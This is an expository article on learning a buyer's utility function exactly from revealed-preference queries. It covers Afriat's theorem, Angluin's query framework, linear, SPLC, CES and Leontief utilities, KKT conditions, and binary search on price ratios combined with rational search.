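# Exact learning of utility functions from revealed-preference queries

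## Background: choices, utility and learning by asking

Exact learning of utility functions from revealed-preference queries is a problem in both economics and learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples or questions a learner needs. A utility function describes a buyer's fixed tastes by giving a number to every possible purchase. The learner cannot see this function. It can only set a budget and a price for each good, then observe what the buyer buys. After a limited number of such trials, it must identify the function exactly. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) have in mind sellers with many products who can experiment with prices to learn how demand will respond when prices change.

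The problem draws on two older bodies of work. Since the 1930s, economists have studied what purchases reveal about tastes, and since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a learner can identify a hidden object by questioning someone who knows it.

### A buyer with a budget

Suppose a shop offers one kilogram of rice and one kilogram of lentils, and sells any fraction of either. A bundle is a list of the amounts bought, here $x = (x_1, x_2)$ with rice first, or a list of $d$ amounts when there are $d$ goods. The price vector $p$ lists the price per unit of each good, so a bundle costs $p \cdot x = p_1x_1 + \dots + p_dx_d$. The budget set contains the bundles on offer that cost no more than the buyer's budget $B$.

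Suppose rice costs 2 per kilogram, lentils cost 4, the budget is 3, and the buyer's utility function is $U(x) = 0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$. A unit of money spent on rice gives $0.4/2 = 0.2$ of utility, and a unit spent on lentils gives $0.6/4 = 0.15$. The buyer therefore buys all the rice, one kilogram, for 2 and spends the remaining 1 on a quarter of a kilogram of lentils. This bundle, $(1, 0.25)$, has utility 0.55. If the price of lentils falls to 2, lentils give more utility per unit of money than rice, and the same buyer with the same budget buys $(0.5, 1)$.

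The buyer's demand function gives the bundle the buyer chooses for every price vector and budget. It needs a tie-breaking rule to return a single bundle. Balcan and colleagues let the buyer take the cheapest of the best bundles, and apply a fixed rule if several are equally cheap. The utility functions $U$ and $10U$ lead to the same purchases because choices depend only on how a utility function ranks the bundles.

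### From purchases to a utility function

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of the consumer on purchases, to free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes. If someone buys bundle $x$ when bundle $y$ would have cost no more, they reveal a preference for $x$ over $y$. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, the same person never reveals the opposite preference.

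A buyer who always favors the more expensive good breaks this rule. Suppose rice costs 2 and lentils cost 4 on Monday, and the buyer spends 3 on $(0.1, 0.7)$. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the buyer spends 3 on $(0.7, 0.1)$. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 1.8 on Monday, and Monday's bundle only 1.8 on Tuesday. Each purchase therefore reveals a preference for the bundle bought over the other bundle, and no utility function that rises with the amounts bought can produce both choices.

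In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban to longer loops, in which a buyer reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$, for $y$ over $z$, and for $z$ over $x$. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) points out that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that one can observe the entire demand function, that is, a purchase for every combination of prices and budget. Nobody has such data, and Afriat (1964) started instead from a finite list of purchases in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, published in 1967.

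The list is $(p^1, x^1), \dots, (p^T, x^T)$, where $x^t$ is the bundle bought at prices $p^t$. The purchase of $x^t$ reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $x^s$ if $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s$, and a strict preference if $x^s$ would have been strictly cheaper. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any loop of revealed preferences that contains a strict one. It is slightly weaker than Houthakker's axiom because it allows a buyer to be indifferent between two bundles. A utility maximiser obeys GARP because utility around a forbidden loop would have to fall at least once and never rise, yet return to its starting value.

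Afriat's theorem supplies the converse. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it as the equivalence of four conditions:

1. Some preference ranking explains the purchases, and under it every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close by.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that $u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$.
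4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases.

Without the proviso in condition 1, every list of purchases would pass, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. Condition 3 makes the theorem practical because its inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can solve them. One can read $u^t$ as the utility of the $t$-th purchase and $\lambda^t$ as the extra utility a little more money would have brought on that occasion.

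The solution also yields a utility function directly:

$$V(x) = \min_t \left[\, u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \,\right].$$

The function $V$ explains the data. At $x^t$, the $t$-th expression in the bracket equals $u^t$, and by the inequalities none of the others is smaller, so $V(x^t) = u^t$. Any bundle $y$ that was affordable on that occasion satisfies $p^t \cdot (y - x^t) \le 0$, so at $y$ the $t$-th expression is at most $u^t$. The minimum $V(y)$ is therefore also at most $u^t$, so no affordable bundle has a higher utility under $V$ than the one bought.

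The theorem also implies, to the surprise of many economists, that if any sensible utility function explains a finite list of purchases at fixed unit prices, a concave one does too. Such a list can therefore never show that a buyer's utility isn't concave.

### Fitting past purchases and predicting new ones

Apply this construction to the rice and lentils. The two purchases in the first example were $x^1 = (1, 0.25)$ at prices $(2, 4)$ and $x^2 = (0.5, 1)$ at prices $(2, 2)$. The inequalities reduce to $u^2 \le u^1 + 2\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 0.5\lambda^2$. One solution among infinitely many is $u^1 = 0$, $u^2 = 1$, $\lambda^1 = \lambda^2 = 1$, and it gives

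$$V(x) = \min\{\,2x_1 + 4x_2 - 3,\;\; 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2\,\}.$$

This function fits both purchases, but it is wrong. The buyer's real utility function was $0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$, and the two functions can lead to different purchases when prices change. If rice costs 5, lentils cost 8 and the budget is 4, the real buyer takes 0.8 kilograms of rice and no lentils, while a buyer with utility $V$ would take half a kilogram of lentils and no rice.

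A better method of fitting the data could not have ruled out the mistake either. At the new prices the two old bundles cost 7 and 10.5, so a buyer with a budget of 4 can afford neither, and every way of spending the money is consistent with the earlier purchases. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe the general situation: at a new budget, past data allow a range of bundles, and the range can shrink as observations accumulate. It need not shrink to a single bundle. Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, note that after any fixed number of observations there are two bundles whose order for the buyer remains undetermined.

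Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, which first appeared in 2012, attribute the problem to the size of the fitted functions. Afriat's $V$ has one piece for each purchase, so its description is as long as the data, and such functions tend to overfit. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra had proved in 2006 that if the learner assumes only that utility is concave and never falls as amounts grow, no finite number of randomly drawn observations guarantees good predictions for every buyer and every source of prices, whatever method the learner uses.

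### Four families of utility functions

The usual remedy is to assume that the buyer's utility function belongs to a family with a known formula, so the learner only has to find the formula's parameters. Balcan and colleagues work with four families that are standard in economics.

A linear utility function has the form

$$U(x) = \sum_j a_j x_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

We can assume without loss of generality that the weights add up to 1, since multiplying $U$ by a positive constant changes no purchase. For example, a buyer might always swap one and a half bags of one brand of coffee for one bag of another, however much of each is already in the cupboard. Goods that can replace each other in this way are substitutes. The buyer takes them in decreasing order of $a_j/p_j$, the utility per unit of money, until the money runs out, so at most one good is bought in part.

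For many goods a constant rate of exchange is implausible, because the first helping is worth more than the fifth. A separable piecewise-linear concave function, SPLC for short, allows for this:

$$U(x) = \sum_j U_j(x_j),$$

where the graph of each $U_j$ consists of straight segments whose slopes decrease. Segment $k$ of good $j$ has a slope $a_{jk}$ and a length $l_{jk}$, and the learner has to find both. Think of someone who needs half a kilogram of lentils for tonight's soup and would merely store the rest. The first half kilogram might be worth 4 per kilogram and everything beyond it 2. "Separable" means that the value of more lentils does not depend on how much rice the buyer has. (The function $V$ above is, apart from a constant, of exactly this kind. Rice has slope 2 throughout, and lentils have slope 4 up to half a kilogram and 2 afterwards.)

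The family with constant elasticity of substitution, CES, has one extra parameter $\rho \le 1$ for how readily the goods replace each other:

$$U(x) = \Big(\sum_j a_j x_j^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

The formula is undefined at $\rho = 0$, so economists use its limit there, the Cobb–Douglas function. In a weekly shop, for example, most people buy both fruit and vegetables, but more of whichever is cheaper. How much more depends on $\rho$. Suppose the weights are equal and the buyer cannot afford all of either good. If vegetables cost twice as much as fruit, a buyer with $\rho = 1/2$ takes four times as much fruit as vegetables, and a buyer with $\rho = -1$ only about 1.4 times as much. The goods are substitutes when $\rho$ is positive and complements when $\rho \le 0$, in the sense that a bundle lacking any one good of positive weight is then worth nothing. Setting $\rho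 = 1$ gives the linear functions.

As $\rho$ goes to minus infinity the formula approaches a Leontief function, in which the goods are useful only in fixed proportions:

$$U(x) = \min_j \frac{x_j}{a_j}, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

For example, a pancake recipe that calls for one part flour to two parts milk has $a = (1/3, 2/3)$. A cook with 0.2 of flour and 0.5 of milk gets $\min\{0.6, 0.75\} = 0.6$, because the flour runs out first and 0.1 of milk is left over. Prices affect how many pancakes the cook can afford to make, but not the ratio of flour to milk they buy.

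### Learning by asking

Choosing a family narrows the search, but a learner that waits for prices to vary by chance may still wait a long time for an informative purchase. It can instead choose the prices itself. The theory of learners that choose their own questions goes back largely to the computer scientist Dana Angluin. In 1987 she published L*, an algorithm that identifies an unknown regular language (a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise) by asking questions about it. According to Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, L* has found many uses, including the design and verification of systems.

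Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set out the general framework. A learner tries to identify a hidden set from a known class of candidates. It can ask certain kinds of question of an oracle, an idealised respondent that answers truthfully. In a membership query, the learner names one item and is told whether it is in the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set. If the proposal is wrong, the oracle returns a counterexample, an item that is in one of the two sets but not the other. The learner cannot choose the counterexample, so a sound method has to work with any of them.

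In Angluin's poker example, the hidden set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query might be whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. An equivalence query might propose the rule that the first hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of equal value. The answer is again no, and the twos against the jacks could be the counterexample, since the twos fit the rule but lose.

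Success means exact identification, so the learner must eventually stop and make a single correct guess. The alternative standard, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, accepts a guess that is probably close to right on randomly drawn examples.

Exact learning can require many queries. Suppose the learner knows only that the hidden set consists of one string of ten binary digits, which leaves 1,024 candidates. An oracle can answer no to every membership query, and no to every equivalence query with the proposed string as the counterexample. Each answer eliminates at most one candidate, so the learner needs 1,023 queries in the worst case. By Valiant's standard, the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to the length of the strings. Exact learning is harder here because a "no" about one string reveals almost nothing about the others. A buyer's response to a set of prices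 is more informative, since it includes an amount for every good.

Balcan and colleagues combined the two traditions by replacing Angluin's oracle with a utility-maximising buyer. Each question is a price vector and a budget, and the answer is the bundle the buyer would choose. For each of the four families, they designed an algorithm that identifies the buyer's utility function exactly after a bounded number of questions.

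## The query model and what exact identification means

In the model of Balcan and colleagues, a market offers one unit of each of $d$ divisible goods, so a bundle is any vector $x$ in $[0,1]^d$. The buyer's utility function $U$ is nonnegative, never decreases when the amount of a good increases, and is concave, meaning a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the same mixture of their utilities.

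A revealed-preference query is a pair $(p, B)$ of a price vector and a budget. The oracle answers with the bundle that solves

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^d} U(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot x \le B.$$

The learner sets the buyer's budget, which a shop cannot do, but a shop can often get the same effect by changing its prices. If prices and budget all rise tenfold, the buyer can afford exactly the same bundles as before, so $(p, B)$ and $(10p, 10B)$ are the same query. A seller who knows that a customer always has 50 to spend, and who controls every price, can therefore pose any query with a positive budget by rescaling the prices.

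The cap of one unit per good is less common. In the standard consumer problem (Levin and Milgrom, *Consumer Theory*, 2004), the consumer can buy any non-negative amounts they can afford. Without a cap, a buyer with a linear utility function could spend the whole budget on the good with the most utility per unit of money. With the cap, the buyer can buy only one unit of that good before moving on to the next, so the learner can get information about several goods from a single answer. The cap also means that a buyer may have money left after buying all the goods available.

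### When several bundles are equally good

The rule that the buyer takes the cheapest of several optimal bundles can make the oracle's answer more informative.

The cook from the previous section has a recipe that calls for one part flour to two parts milk. If flour and milk each cost 1 per unit and the budget is 3, the cook can afford everything on offer, but the milk runs out when only half the flour has been used, so the bundles $(0.5, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ make the same number of pancakes. The cheapest-bundle rule selects $(0.5, 1)$, which shows the recipe's proportions, while $(1, 1)$ would not.

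The rule matters only when the buyer has money left over. Suppose an optimal bundle costs less than $B$. If the market offered a better bundle, the buyer could afford a small step towards it, and that step would raise utility because $U$ is concave. So the market offers no better bundle, and the buyer is as well off as if they owned everything on offer.

The learner can exploit this rule. If every price is 1 and the budget is $d$, the buyer can afford all the goods. A buyer with a linear utility function then leaves out exactly the goods whose weight $a_j$ is zero, so one query finds all of them. Without the rule, the buyer might also buy the worthless goods, and the purchase would then reveal nothing.

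Optimal bundles can also cost the same. If $U(x) = 0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$, rice costs 2 and lentils cost 3, each good gives 0.2 units of utility per unit of money. With a budget of 1, the buyer is equally happy with half a kilogram of rice, a third of a kilogram of lentils, or any way of dividing the money between them. In such cases the model assumes only that the buyer follows some fixed rule, such as taking the lexicographically first bundle.

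*Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2020) makes a harsher assumption about bidders in an auction. Its "adversarial" oracle can return any optimal bundle, and the learner has no control over which. An algorithm that succeeds against such an oracle succeeds under every tie-breaking rule. The numbers that describe a bidder's demand here are all integers, so the learner can avoid ties by adding suitable fractions to the prices.

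### Learning a class from $m$ queries

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of utility functions. An algorithm learns $\mathcal{H}$ from $m$ revealed-preference queries if, for every $U$ in $\mathcal{H}$, it outputs $U$ after at most $m$ answers from the oracle of a buyer whose utility function is $U$.

This is a worst-case requirement. The query budget $m$ may depend on the number of goods $d$ and on the bit length $n$ of the parameters (which must be bounded for any finite $m$ to suffice in general), but not on the buyer. An algorithm that needs ten queries to identify almost every buyer but a thousand to identify one of them has a query budget of a thousand. The definition includes no probability distribution over buyers, so the average number of queries is undefined. The requirement also doesn't cover buyers whose utility functions lie outside $\mathcal{H}$.

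An exact learner's output must predict the buyer's purchase correctly at every price vector and budget, including untried ones. Suppose the buyer's weights for rice and lentils are 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner outputs 0.41 and 0.59. The two functions lead to different purchases only when the price of rice, as a fraction of the price of lentils, is between about 0.667 and 0.695. A statistical learner could accept this mistake if prices in that range are rare, but an exact learner could not.

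The algorithm must also succeed every time. Valiant's standard tolerates a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong predictions and a probability $\delta$ that the whole procedure goes wrong because the random examples were unrepresentative, but the definition above allows neither. In Angluin's terms, a revealed-preference query resembles a membership query, except that the answer is a whole bundle instead of a yes or no. There is no equivalence query with which to test a proposal, so the learner has to determine from the answers alone that only one candidate is left.

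The learner may choose each query based on earlier answers, which can greatly reduce the number of queries it needs. Suppose there are only two goods, lentils and rice, and a kilogram of lentils is worth a whole number of kilograms of rice, from 1 to 16. With a small-budget query, the learner can find out whether that number is above or below the ratio of the two prices. A learner that must fix all its queries in advance needs 15, one for each gap between neighbouring numbers, while one that can wait for each answer halves the range every time and needs four.

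Balcan and colleagues call a query learner efficient if the number of queries it makes grows at most polynomially with the size of the target function, which here means polynomially in $d$ and $n$. This definition does not limit the computation between queries.

### Exact up to what?

Under the literal definition, exact identification is possible only if we choose the class of utility functions carefully. Let $f$ be any strictly increasing function of one variable, and let $W(x) = f(U(x))$. Then $W(x) \ge W(y)$ exactly when $U(x) \ge U(y)$, so the same bundles are optimal for $U$ and $W$ at every price vector and budget, and the same one among them is cheapest. If the tie-breaking rule depends only on the bundles, a buyer with utility $U$ and a buyer with utility $W$ give the same answer to every query. No number of queries can then distinguish $U$ from $W$, so a class that contains both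 is not learnable.

Restricting $U$ to a parametric family removes most of this ambiguity. If $U$ is linear, then $\sqrt{U}$ and $U^2$ lead to the same purchases as $U$, but neither is linear, so neither is a candidate. Only the scale remains undetermined, and the convention that the weights sum to 1 fixes it.

Two linear utility functions whose weights add up to 1 are the same if they always lead to the same purchases. Suppose two linear functions have different ratios $a_1/a_2$. The learner can price the other goods too high for either buyer to choose, set the price ratio $p_1/p_2$ between the two values of $a_1/a_2$, and choose a budget too small to buy all of either good. One buyer will then choose good 1 and the other will choose good 2. Functions that always lead to the same purchases must therefore have the same ratio for every pair of goods, and if their weights also add up to 1,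 those weights are equal.

The other families need conventions of their own:

- For a Leontief function, doubling every $a_j$ halves the utility of every bundle and changes no purchase. Again the $a_j$ must add up to 1.
- For a CES function the weights add up to 1 as well, and the outer exponent is a further convention. When $\rho$ is positive, a buyer who maximises $\sum_j a_j x_j^{\rho}$ makes the same purchases as one who maximises $(\sum_j a_j x_j^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$. With the exponent, doubling every amount doubles the utility.
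- For an SPLC function, the slope $a_{11}$ of the first segment of good 1 is set to 1. The function $V$ in the previous section had slope 2 for rice, and slopes 4 and 2 for lentils. In normalised form these become 1, 2 and 1.

The SPLC family also shows that the goods on offer limit what a learner can find out. If the market never has more than one kilogram of lentils, no purchase can reveal what a second kilogram would be worth. The algorithm for this family looks for segments up to $2^n$ units long, so it needs a market that offers more than one unit of each good.

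The learner cannot determine the scale of $U$ from purchases because the buyer has no other use for the money. Auction theorists usually study a buyer who keeps whatever they do not spend. In a demand query, as *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) defines it, the learner names prices but no budget, and the answer is a set of goods that maximises value minus price. Doubling that buyer's values would change their purchases, because they weigh each good against money. A value query, in which the learner names a bundle and is told its utility, would reveal the scale of $U$ and distinguish $U$ from $\sqrt{U}$.

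### What purchases never reveal

A shopper with the utility function $U(x) = 0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$ and a shopper with the utility function $\sqrt{U}$ buy the same bundle at every price vector and budget.

For the first shopper, an empty basket, a half basket $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a full basket $(1, 1)$ have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, so the second half of the basket adds as much as the first. For the second shopper, the utilities are 0, about 0.71 and 1, so the first half adds more than twice as much as the second. If these differences measure how strongly each shopper feels, the shoppers feel quite differently about getting a full basket instead of a half. Their purchases can't show this difference, because a purchase shows only which bundle the shopper ranks higher.

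Their attitudes to risk differ too. Suppose each can choose between getting the half basket for certain and a ticket that wins the full basket with probability $q$ and otherwise wins nothing. If they maximise expected utility, the first shopper prefers the ticket when $q$ is above 0.5, and the second only when $q$ is above about 0.71. This choice never arises in a shop that sells known goods at known prices.

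A learner can find out more by offering lotteries. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), the learner proposes a lottery over a fixed list of options, and a person accepts it if its expected utility reaches their private threshold. One person in the paper's example has utilities 1, 0.6 and 0.2 for three options and a threshold of 0.6, so they accept either of the first two options and reject the third. The learner mixes the rejected option with each accepted one and searches for the smallest probability of the accepted option at which the person accepts the mixture. That probability is 1/2 for the first option and 1 for the second.

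The algorithm then gives the rejected option the value 0 and each accepted option the reciprocal of its probability, which yields 2, 1 and 0. Adjacent values are equally far apart, as they are in the person's real utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, where each step is 0.4. The algorithm can't recover those original utilities because the zero and the unit of the scale are still conventions.

Economists have long disputed whether such numbers also measure strength of feeling about things that are certain. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, quotes Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and Peter Wakker, who considered it disputable to apply utilities derived from risky choices to decisions without risk. Exact learning from purchases does not depend on who is right, because the learned weights describe which exchanges a buyer will make, not how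 much pleasure the goods give. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, mean that this buyer will always exchange one and a half kilograms of rice for one of lentils.

### Marginal utility per unit of money

To infer a utility function from a purchase, the learner needs to know what makes a bundle optimal. At an optimal bundle, the buyer cannot gain utility by moving money from one good to another. For example, if the last coin spent on rice would have brought more utility if spent on lentils, and lentils were still available, the buyer should have bought more lentils and less rice.

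The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions make this precise. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker presented them in 1950, although William Karush had established similar results in 1939, as Osborne notes in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*. Suppose for now that $U$ is differentiable and all prices are positive. We attach a non-negative number, called a multiplier, to each constraint: $\mu$ to the budget, $\mu_j$ to the cap $x_j \le 1$, and $\nu_j$ to the requirement $x_j \ge 0$. At an optimal bundle there are multipliers such that, for every good $j$,

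$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_j} = \mu p_j + \mu_j - \nu_j,$$

and

$$\mu\,(B - p \cdot x) = 0, \qquad \mu_j(1 - x_j) = 0, \qquad \nu_j x_j = 0.$$

The equations in the second line say that a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. If the buyer takes some of good $j$, then $\nu_j = 0$, and if they don't take all of good $k$, then $\mu_k = 0$. Dividing the first equation by the price therefore gives, for any good $j$ with $x_j > 0$ and any good $k$ with $x_k < 1$,

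$$\frac{\partial U/\partial x_j}{p_j} \;\ge\; \mu \;\ge\; \frac{\partial U/\partial x_k}{p_k}.$$

Every good the buyer takes gives at least as much marginal utility per unit of money as any good they could have taken more of. If the buyer takes some but not all of each of two goods, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two rates are equal.

In the first purchase of the previous section, the rates were 0.2 for rice and 0.15 for lentils. Since the buyer took only part of the lentils, one more unit of money would bring 0.15 units of utility, so $\mu = 0.15$. Rice cost 2, so the multiplier on its cap is $0.4 - 0.15 \times 2 = 0.1$. If more rice were on offer, the buyer would buy it with money now spent on lentils, for a net gain of 0.1 units of utility per extra kilogram of rice.

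For a concave function the conditions are also sufficient. Let $x$ satisfy them and let $y$ be any other affordable bundle. Concavity gives

$$U(y) \le U(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_j}(y_j - x_j),$$

and by the KKT equations the sum on the right equals

$$\mu\,(p \cdot y - B) + \sum_j \mu_j(y_j - 1) - \sum_j \nu_j y_j.$$

No term here is positive, so $U(y) \le U(x)$.

The conditions again show why a learner cannot distinguish $U$ from its increasing transformations by observing purchases. If $f$ is differentiable with a positive derivative, replacing $U$ by $f(U)$ multiplies every marginal utility at $x$ by the same number, $f'(U(x))$, so the comparisons between goods do not change.

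How much a learner can infer from one answer depends on the family of utility functions. For a linear function, the marginal utility of good $j$ is $a_j$, so a purchase with $x_j > 0$ and $x_k < 1$ shows that $a_j/a_k \ge p_j/p_k$. The purchase of $(1, 0.25)$ at prices $(2, 4)$ shows that $a_1/a_2$ is at least 1/2, and the later purchase of $(0.5, 1)$ at prices $(2, 2)$ shows that it is at most 1. The true value is 2/3, but many other values in that range also fit. Each answer gives only bounds unless the buyer takes a fraction of each of two goods.

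An SPLC function has no derivative at the points where its slope changes. Treating each segment as a separate good with its own cap $l_{jk}$ avoids this problem. The buyer then takes segments in decreasing order of $a_{jk}/p_j$. Because each good's slopes decrease, the buyer always finishes its first segment before starting its second.

A Leontief function has no derivative at the bundles that matter, but a direct argument replaces the calculus. To reach utility $u$, the buyer needs $u a_j$ of every good, which costs $u \sum_j a_j p_j$. The buyer continues until the money or one of the goods runs out, and takes nothing superfluous, so

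$$x_j = \beta a_j, \qquad \beta = \min\left\{\frac{B}{\sum_k a_k p_k},\; \frac{1}{\max_k a_k}\right\}.$$

With a CES function and $\rho < 1$, a buyer with some money takes a positive amount of every good that has positive weight. When $\rho$ is positive, this is because the marginal utility of a good grows without limit as its amount approaches zero. When $\rho \le 0$, it is because a bundle that lacks one of these goods is worth nothing. If the budget is also too small to exhaust any good, the rates are equal for every pair of these goods. The marginal utility of good $j$ is $a_j (U(x)/x_j)^{1-\rho}$, so

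$$\left(\frac{x_j}{x_k}\right)^{1-\rho} = \frac{a_j/p_j}{a_k/p_k}.$$

This explains the two ratios of fruit to vegetables in the previous section. With equal weights and vegetables at twice the price of fruit, the ratio raised to the power $1-\rho$ must equal 2. The learner knows the prices and the amounts but not the weights or $\rho$, so the same formula gives an equation in those unknowns for each pair of goods. A linear buyer's choices would usually give only an inequality.

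## Linear and piecewise-linear utilities: binary search on prices

When a buyer with a linear utility function chooses between two goods, the purchase shows only whether the ratio of the goods' weights is above or below the ratio of their prices. A learner that sets the prices can choose the next price ratio at the middle of the remaining range of possible weight ratios, so each answer halves the range. Balcan and colleagues base their algorithms for linear and piecewise-linear utility functions on this search. The search finds an exact value because the parameters are fractions with a limited number of digits, so a short enough range contains only one candidate.

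### Finding one ratio of weights

The learner first uses the query from the previous section to find the goods of zero weight. (The published lemma gives the query's budget as $n$, but the proof requires the sum of the prices, which is $d$.) The learner then sets those goods aside and picks any of the others as good 1.

Because the weights add up to 1, it is enough to find the ratios $r_j = a_j/a_1$. Then $a_1 = 1/(1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} r_j)$ and $a_j = r_j a_1$.

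To find $r_j$, the learner prices good 1 at 1, good $j$ at some $p$, and every other good at $2^{10n}$. No weight is more than $2^{2n}$ times another, so the other goods all give less utility per unit of money than good 1. The buyer prefers good $j$ if $a_j/p > a_1$, which means $r_j > p$, and prefers good 1 if $r_j < p$. The budget is $B = \min\{1, p\}$. One unit of the preferred good costs at least $B$, so the buyer spends the whole budget on it.

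A purchase of good $j$ alone therefore shows that $r_j \ge p$, and a purchase of good 1 alone shows that $r_j \le p$. A buyer who takes some of both must be indifferent, so $r_j = p$ and the search ends.

Suppose a buyer's weights for rice and lentils are in the ratio 3 to 5, or $3/8$ and $5/8$ after normalisation. The learner knows only that the weights are in a ratio of two whole numbers from 1 to 7. The ratio $r$ of the lentil weight to the rice weight is then at most 7, so the search can start with the range from 0 to 8. Rice always costs 1 per kilogram, and the price of lentils never falls below 1, so the budget is always 1.

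| Price of lentils | Purchase | Range left for $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 kg of rice | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 kg of rice | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 kg of lentils | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 kg of lentils | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | 1 kg of rice | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| 1.625 | 0.62 kg of lentils | 1.625 to 1.75 |
| 1.6875 | 1 kg of rice | 1.625 to 1.6875 |

After the fifth purchase, three ratios of whole numbers up to 7 are still possible: $3/2$, $5/3$ and $7/4$. The ends of the range count because a buyer can be indifferent there. For example, a buyer with weights in the proportion 4 to 7 would have been indifferent at a price of 1.75 and might still have bought rice. The sixth purchase rules out $3/2$, the seventh rules out $7/4$, and only $5/3$ remains.

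### Recovering the fraction from an interval

The learner cannot stop at a narrow range and guess a value inside it, because even a slightly wrong ratio leads to wrong predictions at some prices. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) therefore assumes that every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$. The bit length $n$ serves the same purpose for Balcan and colleagues.

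A limit on the digits helps because fractions with small denominators cannot be very close together. Let $a/b$ and $c/e$ be two different fractions whose denominators are at most $Q$. Then

$$\left|\frac{a}{b} - \frac{c}{e}\right| = \frac{|ae - bc|}{be} \ge \frac{1}{Q^2},$$

because $ae - bc$ is a whole number other than zero. An interval shorter than $1/Q^2$ thus contains at most one such fraction. In the example $Q = 7$, and nine halvings always suffice, since they reduce an interval of length 8 to $1/64$, which is less than $1/49$. Seven were enough for this buyer because there are few candidates near $5/3$.

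The learner still has to work out which fraction the interval contains. The blog post *Rational Search* (2007) notes that the learner could go through all the fractions. This takes no further queries, but the number of fractions grows like $Q^2$. A faster method uses the mediant $(a+c)/(b+e)$ of two fractions $a/b$ and $c/e$, which lies between them. The learner starts with $0/1$ and $1/0$, where $1/0$ stands for infinity, and takes their mediant. If the mediant is below the interval, it replaces the lower fraction, and if it is above the interval, it replaces the upper one.

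For the interval from 1.625 to 1.6875, the mediants are $1/1$ (too small), $2/1$ (too large), $3/2$ (too small) and $5/3$, which is inside. These steps follow a path down the Stern–Brocot tree, which contains each positive fraction once. Reaching $1/Q$ takes about $Q$ steps, but a computer can jump over a run of steps in the same direction. With such jumps, the work grows in proportion to $\log Q$.

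The learner could halve the list of candidates instead of the interval. There are 35 different ratios of whole numbers up to 7, so six comparisons would be enough. With numbers of 30 binary digits, however, the list has roughly $7 \times 10^{17}$ entries, and its middle entry is much harder to compute than the midpoint of an interval.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since 1979 under the name "rational search". Weyers and Vinodchandran (2026), in *Fast Rational Search via Stern-Brocot Tree*, credit Stephen Kwek and Kurt Mehlhorn with a 2003 algorithm that finds a fraction between 0 and 1 in at most $2\log_2 Q + O(1)$ comparisons. It repeatedly halves the interval until its width is $1/Q^2$, then computes the one fraction left. No method based on yes-or-no comparisons can improve on this by more than an additive constant, because the number of candidates is of order $Q^2$.

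Weyers and Vinodchandran propose a different algorithm, which uses the comparisons themselves to move down the Stern–Brocot tree. In their trial with 1,000 random fractions with denominators up to 1,000, the tree search took 15.1 comparisons on average and 23 at most, while Kwek and Mehlhorn's halving algorithm took 20.7 on average and 21 at most. An exact learner's query budget must cover the worst case, so halving suits it better.

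The tree search needs no advance bound on $Q$, the larger of the true numerator and denominator, and it takes at most about $2.58\log_2 Q + 2$ comparisons. But it stops when a comparison reports equality, and a purchase need not reveal that the buyer is indifferent. Suppose the buyer always puts lentils before rice in a tie. If $r$ is exactly $5/3$, this buyer answers any finite list of queries the same way as some buyer whose ratio is very slightly higher, so the learner needs a bound on the bit length to know when to stop.

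### The number of queries for a linear buyer

Balcan and colleagues assume that the numerator and denominator of each weight have at most $n$ binary digits. Their search starts with the interval from 0 to $2^{2n}$ and halves it $4n + 1$ times, which leaves an interval of width $2^{-(2n+1)}$. It then rounds to a fraction with a denominator of at most $2^n$.

These numbers are correct if all the weights share a denominator $D$. If $a_j = u_j/D$ and $a_1 = u_1/D$, then $a_j/a_1 = u_j/u_1$, where $u_1$ is at most $2^n$. Two different candidates therefore differ by at least $2^{-2n}$, which is twice the final width.

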